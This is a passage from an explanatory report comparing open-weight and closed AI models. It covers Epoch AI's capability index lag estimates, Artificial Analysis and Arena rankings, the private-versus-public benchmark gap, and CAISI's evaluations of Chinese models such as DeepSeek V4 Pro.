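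Epoch AI also warned that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was, because some recent open-weight models did not yet have enough test results for a score. The table published with the May 2026 estimate suggests that the warning was right. In October 2025, the best open-weight model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, at 139.6, about 10 points behind GPT-5. In the later table, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scores 145.8, about 4 points behind GPT-5 Pro, the best closed model at the end of October 2025, at 150.2.

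The models that closed the gap were not quite the ones Epoch AI expected. It had said OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would probably beat R1, but in the later table gpt-oss-120b's score is 140.8, below R1's, which has risen to 142.2.

Existing scores also change when new results come in. In October, o3 was about 6 points behind GPT-5, and Epoch AI used that difference to illustrate its 7-point gap. By May the difference was under 3 points, probably partly because the scoring method had changed. The October table scored each setting of a model separately, so GPT-5 had a score of 150.0 with medium reasoning effort and 148.5 with high effort. The May table gives each model one score for all its settings.

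### Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026

The estimate of 29 May 2026 covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and uses a different calculation. Epoch AI worked through the period one day at a time:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those released by that day.
2. Draw a new set of benchmark scores at random from the full set, with replacement, so that some scores appear twice and others drop out. Calculate everyone's ECI again from this new set. Repeat this many times.
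3. In each of these resampled versions, compare the open-weight model with every model that has held the top score in the past.
4. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the versions, count it as having caught up with that earlier leader.
5. Find the most recent date on which the leader was a model that the open-weight model has caught up with. The number of days since then is the lag for that day.

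The published estimate is the average of the lags for all 148 days.

Comparing the two models within the same resampled version matters because resampling can shift the whole scale. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, yet its 90% interval in the May table runs from 146 to 158. Much of that width probably comes from shifts that affect all the strong models together. If a resample raises both models' scores by 5 points, their order stays the same. Checking only whether the two models' published intervals overlap would therefore produce far too many ties.

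The 5% threshold is easy to pass, as later figures for closed models show. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model and the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If both Claude models were open-weight, a 5% threshold would count Opus 5.5, with a 28% chance of being better than Astra, as having caught up, and Fable 5.1, with a 1% chance, as still behind.

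Under this rule, an open-weight model can count as having caught up when it is probably worse, because it needs to win only 5% of the comparisons against a stronger model. Poor data also shorten the estimated lag. A model with few test results has a very uncertain score, which makes it more likely to reach 5%, so more testing could make it look further behind.

With this lenient rule, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, compared with six under a strict rule. It also found an average score gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the trend of 14 points a year, closed models take almost seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the strict estimate of the lag. This is only a rough check, because the frontier moves in jumps.

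Epoch AI described the new result as slightly larger than October's, but the difference is too small to show that open-weight models were falling further behind. The new estimate of four months is well inside October's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two estimates use different averaging methods. The 2026 interval for the score gap is narrower partly because the data cover a shorter period, with no moment like the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 had nearly closed the gap.

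Epoch AI says its estimate of the lag may be too short because some closed models are unreleased and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

### A worked case: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.60 in the Epoch AI table. To find its lag, we need the date when a closed model first passed that score.

GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 7 October 2025, scored 150.21, slightly too low to match Kimi K2.6. The next closed model to set a record was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.45 on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind when it came out.

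Under the lenient rule, the lag depends on which closed record-holders are clearly better than Kimi K2.6. The last column of this table gives the lag on 20 April for each possible case.

| Closed record-holder | Released | ECI | Lead over Kimi K2.6 | Lag if this is the first model clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 1.85 | 153 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 2.59 | 130 days |
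| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 4.29 | 74 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 | 5.03 | 60 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 6.13 | 46 days |

The published scores alone are not enough to choose a row, because the 5% test uses resampled versions of them. Over the whole period, the lenient rule shortened the average lag by about two months. If it did the same here, Kimi K2.6's lag would be around three months, between the GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex rows.

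Changing the score needed to be "clearly ahead" by less than 3 points can therefore change the lag from five months to two and a half. The table also shows why the lag can be short even when the lead is large. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which was only 46 days old. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.35, and the gap grew to almost 8 points.

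On 28 May, the last day of the period, Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model in the table, and its strict lag had grown from 153 to 191 days.

The strict rule has its own weakness, because a tiny difference in scores can change the lag a lot. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, came out on 27 January 2026 and scores 148.22, less than a tenth of a point above the 148.13 of OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.5 was GPT-5, in August 2025, so the strict lag is 173 days. If Kimi K2.5 had scored a tenth of a point lower, the count would start with o3-pro and the lag would be 231 days, almost two months longer. No benchmark can measure a difference of a tenth of an ECI point. Averaging over many days and models reduces this effect somewhat, but five months of data contain only a handful of record-breaking open-weight releases.

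### Estimates on the Artificial Analysis indexes

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes the other widely used indexes. Its Intelligence Index combines a smaller set of current, difficult benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects.

yaroslavvb used version 4.1 of this index, with data from 17 June 2026, to calculate how far behind each record-breaking open-weight model was on its release day. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, which matched Claude 3 Opus. The shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the recent lags were between 2 and 3.5 months.

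Scores for older models on this index are less reliable. Because yaroslavvb applied the 2026 version to models of every age, the models from 2023 score very low, and their order is noisy. The index ranked Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, above stronger open-weight models of the time such as Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, so yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand. The logistic curve predicts this problem, because a benchmark far too hard for a group of models gives all of them scores near zero and can't rank them.

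That may be why DeepSeek-V3 looks so far behind on the Intelligence Index, where it only matches Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI it scores 133, 6 points higher than Claude 3 Opus. The first closed model to reach 133 was o1-mini, in September 2024, so the lag is about three and a half months on the ECI, compared with almost ten on the Intelligence Index.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time, to avoid the version changes in the same company's Intelligence Index. For each major open-weight release, he measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the weights became public. This is the strict rule, with no allowance for error.

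| Open-weight model | Lag at release on an Artificial Analysis index | Strict lag at release on the ECI (May 2026 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days (Raschka) | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days (Raschka) | 34 days |

Both columns use the same rule, so the differences come from the scores. For example, a lag of 130 days for R1 goes back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. On the ECI, R1 scores 3 points higher than o1-mini and 4 points higher than o1-preview, so the first closed model to match it was the full version of o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December. Depending on the scores, R1 either took four months to match the first reasoning models or was a month behind a much better one.

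The ECI lags are shorter for all three of these older models, but the 2026 lag is not. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the ECI under the strict rule, while yaroslavvb's recent lags were mostly 2 to 3.5 months. One reason may be that the May ECI table had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the shortest lag on the Intelligence Index and came out more than a month before the end of the period. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public test results, so its calculation kept using Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model.

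### The position in December 2026

The most recent estimate is from 3 December 2026. According to Raschka, the best closed model on the Progress Index that day was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so open-weight models were about three months behind.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The release of Fable 5.2 during that time did not affect the lag, but the score gap was 31 points by December.

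Raschka gives a separate lag for American open-weight models, the best of which was Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December. It scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, so by 3 December the lag was 177 days, or about six months. Ergo did not change the open frontier, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 14 points ahead. The three-month figure covers the best model anyone can download, and the six-month figure is relevant to people who can't or won't use Chinese models. Together they put the leading American open-weight model about three months behind the leading Chinese one.

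Epoch AI last estimated the lag on the general ECI in May, when the best score in its table was GPT-5.5 Pro's 159. Bogaart and colleagues reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The switch to the Bayesian method explains little of the rise, because it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Closed models gained roughly 15 points in 200 days, about twice the earlier rate of 14 points a year. The four-month average lag therefore describes a period of slower progress. If the lag in months stayed the same at the faster rate, the gap in points would be about twice as large.

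## Public tests, private tests and human votes

Developers can download many of the benchmarks behind the capability indexes and prepare their models for them. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, their models will look closer to the frontier than they are. The lag should then be longer on private benchmarks, whose tasks the testers withhold so that developers cannot easily train on them. Ihle and colleagues (2026) measured the lag on both kinds of benchmark in *How far behind are open models?* and found it almost twice as long on the private ones.

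### A clock for every score

Håvard Ihle runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. The team's study used 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, mostly from Epoch AI's collection of results. On most of them, the team set a threshold at every 5 percentage points. Each of the study's roughly 110 data points is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it.

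For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on various benchmarks on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so the lag for each of those was 4.3 months. If the same two models set the lag for several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counts that lag only once.

As of late May 2026, open-weight models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Restricting the study to Chinese open-weight models gave nearly the same results from July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and a notably longer lag before then. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In yaroslavvb's figures on the Artificial Analysis index, however, the lag shrank after December 2024.

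The threshold method tends to give longer lags than the strict rule does on release day, because it counts the lower scores a new model passes as well as the highest score it reaches. A reader asked how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could have produced a ten-month lag on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 when a closed model from July 2025 had already beaten it. The team replied that K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind, but it was the first open-weight model to pass a threshold that closed models had passed about ten months earlier, and the study measures the lag between those two dates.

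The lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests is not directly comparable to Epoch AI's average of four months on the ECI, because part of the difference comes from how the lags were counted. Comparing private with public benchmarks is fairer, since Ihle and colleagues used the same method for both.

### Contamination and tuning to the test

Contamination is the simplest way for a public benchmark to mislead, and it can happen by accident. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, including pages where people post benchmark questions and discuss solutions. Developers can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases and translations are harder to catch. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer to a question it could not otherwise solve.

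Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without leaked answers. SemiAnalysis describes how they can build many practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's and train the model on those. They can also try several versions of the model and keep the one with the best score. The model does get better at that kind of task, but the gain may not carry over to other work.

A private benchmark prevents most contamination but only some of the tuning. Developers can't see the tasks, but they usually know what kind to expect and can tune their models on similar ones. Ihle and colleagues suspect that developers do tune for private benchmarks, though less than for public ones, and that the lag is therefore even longer on real work than on private tests, but they call this speculation.

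These practices can explain the study's result only if open-weight developers tune more than closed ones do, or filter their data less carefully. That is plausible because large closed developers can learn from the feedback of many paying customers, while a newly released open-weight model gets much of its early attention from its scores. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, wrote in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Interconnects also names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind.

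But the private and public benchmarks in the study also differ in content. The public ones are mostly exams in science, mathematics and general knowledge, plus some programming. The private ones include visual puzzles, trick questions, very long texts and research-level mathematics, and open-weight models may be worse at those tasks. Ihle and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by subject and found the longest lag on reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data could not show whether the secrecy or the type of task was responsible. A cleaner experiment would be to publish half of one benchmark's tasks, keep the other half private and compare the lags a year later.

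### How far to trust the private-test figure

Score quality also differs between the two groups. The team had Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, check where each benchmark's scores came from.

| Where the scores came from | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One tester ran every model in a comparable way | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons |
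| Mostly so, with a serious caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Largely developers' own scores or submissions, or tests run in different ways | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

The collection had almost no Humanity's Last Exam scores for Chinese open-weight models, so the team added five by hand from public sources. Every open-weight "first" on that benchmark comes from these self-reported scores. Since developers choose the settings for their own tests, these scores could shorten the measured lag on public tests even without contamination or tuning. The top row has three benchmarks of each kind, and comparing only those six would be more convincing than the published averages, which use all 17.

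Ihle and colleagues list several problems that could make the lag on private tests look too long, including errors by the companies that host the models. Testers who want to keep their tasks secret often avoid sending them to the Chinese developers of open-weight models, and instead rent the models from other companies that promise not to store the data. The testers of WeirdML and FrontierMath do this, and so does METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete. These hosts sometimes set up a model incorrectly, which makes it perform slightly worse than it should. Testers can compare several hosts, but a small drop in performance is hard to detect.

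A rough calculation suggests that hosting cannot explain the whole difference. At the ECI's trend of 14 points a year, four months of progress equals a little under 5 points. On Epoch AI's curve for WeirdML, 5 ECI points correspond to about 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale. People would probably notice if a host lowered a model's WeirdML score by that much. A smaller loss could still matter if it kept a model from narrowly passing an old record.

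SemiAnalysis avoided the hosting problem in August 2026 by running most of its tests itself, with the software and settings that were normal when each open-weight model came out. On four recent benchmarks of long practical tasks, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Both figures fall within the study's range of 4 to 6 months for public tests. SemiAnalysis did not run the eight private benchmarks, where hosting matters most.

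Luck also affects the measured lag. Suppose five closed models and one open-weight model all have a true level of 48% on some benchmark, with a typical random error of 3 points. Each has about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50%, but the chance that at least one of the five closed models does so is about 77%, and one such score is enough to start the clock. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score and lengthens the measured lag. Ihle and colleagues did not correct for this effect, but suggested that the ECI's statistics might help estimate it.

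Few benchmarks cover all the important models. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have passed it first and changed the lag substantially. If so, the data point was dropped. The team overruled some of these judgements, always to restore a point. It published Opus's reasons, so others can check them. Using a closed developer's model to help measure closed developers' lead is a little awkward, but the larger weakness is that neither humans nor AI can be sure how an untested model would have scored.

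As on the ECI, missing scores probably affect the newest open-weight models most. The same reader asked about DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested it on ARC-AGI-2, but the team left the result out because CAISI had run the test differently from the official one. A team member said they had expected V4 Pro to shorten the lag more than it had so far, and that new scores could change the results.

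Finally, some private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. To test closed models on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, testers send the puzzles to the developers' services, and the organisers acknowledge some risk of leaks. The open-weight models run on other companies' servers, so their developers don't see the puzzles. Any leak would therefore help closed models reach a given score earlier, which would lengthen the measured lag. This risk affects four of the eight private benchmarks.

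Hosting, luck and leaks all inflate the measured lag on private tests, so the true lag is probably shorter than 8 to 10 months. It is probably still longer than on public tests, because Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Another way to stop developers from learning the answers is to use a test with no fixed correct answers. On Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, visitors type any request they like, two models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its main text ranking.

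Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates the strength of every competitor from the results of pairs:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. Fitting it gives the scores that best explain all the votes together. Two models can be compared even if they never meet, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A would be expected to beat C. Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

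Arena's voters like long, nicely formatted answers, so Arena estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and removes that effect from its standard text ranking.

### How close open-weight models come on Arena

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Arena scores to track the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. The table adds Arena's figures for late November 2026 and the share of votes the formula implies, excluding ties.

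| Date | Best open-weight model | Points behind the best closed model | Implied wins for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 | about 40 | 56% |

In August 2024, voters could hardly tell the best open-weight model from the best closed one. The gap between them grew again when closed developers released reasoning models such as o1-preview. Even so, a typical voter in 2026 would prefer the open-weight model's answer more than four times out of ten.

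The previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gave the gap as a percentage, which fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The 2026 edition gives 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another for March 2026, probably because 49 points is 3.3% of the closed model's score and 3.4% of the open one's. These percentages mean very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for the ECI. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the March gap to about 2% without changing any predicted vote.

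The scores also depend on the version of the ranking. For February 2025, the 2025 edition put the best Chinese model 23 points behind the best American one, but the 2026 edition put DeepSeek-R1 only 5 points behind o1. The later edition used scores corrected for style, which may explain the difference. In one Arena ranking without that correction, the best open-weight model is from the Chinese company Xiaomi and ranks 11th, 35 points behind the leader. With the correction, Arena ranked Kimi K3 20th, ahead of the Xiaomi models.

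Kimi K3 got the most attention of any open-weight model on Arena. On 16 July 2026 it topped the ranking for front-end code, the visible part of websites and apps. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reports that K3 scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Moonshot's previous model had ranked 18th. In the text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

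At that point K3 was not yet open-weight, since Moonshot had only promised to publish the weights on 27 July. On that same day, Arena added Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, to its text and code rankings (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

The tie with GPT-5.6 Sol also understates K3's lag, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not the best closed model on Arena's text ranking. By late November, K3's text score had settled at 1,487, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had listed since 6 February, scored 1,496. Under the strict rule, K3 was therefore at least 171 days behind when its weights were due.

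Arena's text ranking is also not very sensitive to recent progress. In November, a high-effort version of Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and Claude Fable 5.2, released nine months after Opus 4.6, scored 1,502. The closed frontier rose steeply on the ECI over those nine months. Arena describes the ranking as a test of everyday chat, and models from early 2026 may already have answered most everyday questions about as well as voters can judge. If so, open-weight models would look close to closed ones for the same reason they do on saturated benchmarks. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. On Arena's scale, that lead would mean winning about 63% of the time.

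### The dispute over Arena's votes

Developers can also tune a model to voters' preferences. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 2 million Arena votes on 243 models and argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. The paper discloses that most of the team worked at Cohere, which makes open-weight models and had complained to Arena about how seldom its own model appeared.

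Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. Arena let companies enter several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Every score contains some luck, so the best of many scores will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them.

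Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of this choice and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

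Arena's figure is about right if luck is the only cause. In its ranking, a model with around 4,000 votes has a margin of error of about 10 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions should score about 2.2 standard deviations, or 11 points, too high. That is more than the gap between open-weight and closed models in August 2024, but about a quarter of the gap in November 2026.

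The versions of a model that companies test differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. If a company releases the version that voters prefer, much of the gain may last. Arena regards choosing models this way as a benefit because it helps companies find their best ones, while Singh and colleagues regard it as fitting a model to one website. To test whether such gains carry over to other tasks, they trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so this is not a test of human votes. Singh and colleagues say that ArenaHard results agree very closely with Arena's ranking.

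Llama 4 is the best-known case. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta of using specialised versions to raise its ranking and perhaps of training on test data, which Meta disputed. In November 2026, the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1,327 in the text ranking, below the 1,336 of Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B, released nine months earlier.

Private testing could therefore raise the scores of either open or closed models. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing open-weight models, while most of the versions Google tested belonged to Gemini, which is closed. Access to data favoured closed developers more clearly. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena showed some companies' models in up to 34% of a day's votes and others in about 3%. It had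 also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and 64% of the removed models were open. If developers can train on the questions Arena's visitors ask, those with more data will score better, so some of the closed models' lead on Arena may come from Arena's own choices.

Arena replied that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors preferred them. Since September 2025, it has marked an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which removes most of the effect of luck. In May 2026, it began correcting for voters' preference for the answer on the left. Neither change corrects for a developer training its model to please Arena's visitors, because the new votes come from the same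 kind of visitor.

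## Government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

Governments can test models on tasks they never publish, and they have no models to sell. In the United States, CAISI does this testing. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. It has published four general evaluations so far, all of open-weight models.

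| Strongest Chinese model tested | Published | CAISI's comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Not given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 | About 6 months, from release dates |

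CAISI's later assessments of Chinese models cover only hacking. It tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July 2026 and published its results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

### DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering ability, security and censorship. The ability gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI reported only score gaps and did not estimate the lag in months.

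Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI (2025) found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows percentage scores on six of the eight benchmarks, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
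| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

How far a Chinese model appeared to lag depended on the mix of tests. Kimi K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5 on the science questions and beat it on one mathematics contest, but trailed it by more than 30 points on Cybench.

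### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that it was about 8 months behind the frontier.

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
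| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Estimated score | All domains | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

Two of the benchmarks use tasks that developers cannot download. PortBench, which CAISI built, asks a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language and checks the result with hidden tests. The ARC-AGI-2 set consists of puzzles that its organisers keep off the internet, though CAISI notes that a few third parties may have seen them. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

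On the software and hacking tasks, the models worked as agents, taking many steps with the same simple scaffold. CAISI limited each model to 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking set, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the weighted total is the number of tokens the model writes, plus 23% of the different tokens it reads, plus 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. Repeats matter because an agent rereads its own record at each step. For example, an agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, or 20 million counting repeats, has used 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens, which is within the larger limit.

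The budget makes the runs comparable, but it favours models that use few tokens to reach an answer. DeepSeek's tokens are cheap, so a user might let V4 Pro work for longer than CAISI did. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of the prompt, the scaffold and the budget.

### What the scores of 1260, 999 and 800 mean

CAISI uses the one-parameter form of item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index, to combine results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It treats each task as an exam question, whereas Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one question. CAISI gives the five domains equal weight, and does the same for the benchmarks within each domain.

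A model with a 200-point lead has about three times the odds of solving a given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 75% of the time. If the weaker model solves it 10% of the time, the stronger one solves it about 25% of the time. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, as on Arena's scale.

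Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

These ratios are for a single task, and the differences between benchmark averages look smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro scored 46%, an odds ratio of only 4.4. Averages hide part of the difference because they include easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that neither solves.

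CAISI estimates the 8-month lag in two ways. The first compares V4 Pro with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and whose estimated ability is close to V4 Pro's. The second fits one straight trend line to the record-setting American models and another to the Chinese ones, and the American line is roughly 8 months ahead. The second estimate depends less on which company released a model last, because trend lines smooth out the jumps in the frontier.

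Random error in the scores hardly affects the result, and the choice of benchmarks affects it far more. If GPT-5 scores about 800, as V4 Pro does, then American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or a little over 50 a month. V4 Pro's margin of error is 28 points, or about two weeks of progress at that rate.

### Two months or eight

The results in DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those models were about 2 months old, so the results imply a lag of about 2 months.

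CAISI's results are consistent with DeepSeek's on six of the nine benchmarks (the three mathematics contests, GPQA-Diamond, FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified), where V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. On the other three (ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking set), V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. The whole disagreement comes from these three, none of which DeepSeek had used in its report.

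CAISI's method of combining benchmarks gives extra weight to the hacking set, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, the three on which V4 Pro trails badly. If CAISI applies its shares to these nine benchmarks alone, the hacking set and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the total, because each is the only benchmark in its domain. PortBench counts for a tenth, so the three make up half of the total. Each mathematics contest counts for a fifteenth. V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 in a plain average of the nine percentages and 8 points behind with CAISI's shares.

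The mathematics contests deserve less weight because GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro all score between 92% and 100% on them, so the results show little about which model is better. V4 Pro's 5-point lead over Opus 4.6 on OTIS-AIME, which has only 30 problems, amounts to about one and a half problems.

Contamination and tuning could also explain the pattern, since the three benchmarks that separate the models include the only two withheld ones. But the third, the hacking set, is public, and all three are also harder than the rest. These nine scores are not enough to tell how much of V4 Pro's weakness comes from the secrecy of the tasks and how much from their difficulty. Ihle and colleagues had the same problem with their private benchmarks.

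### Grounds for doubting the 8 months

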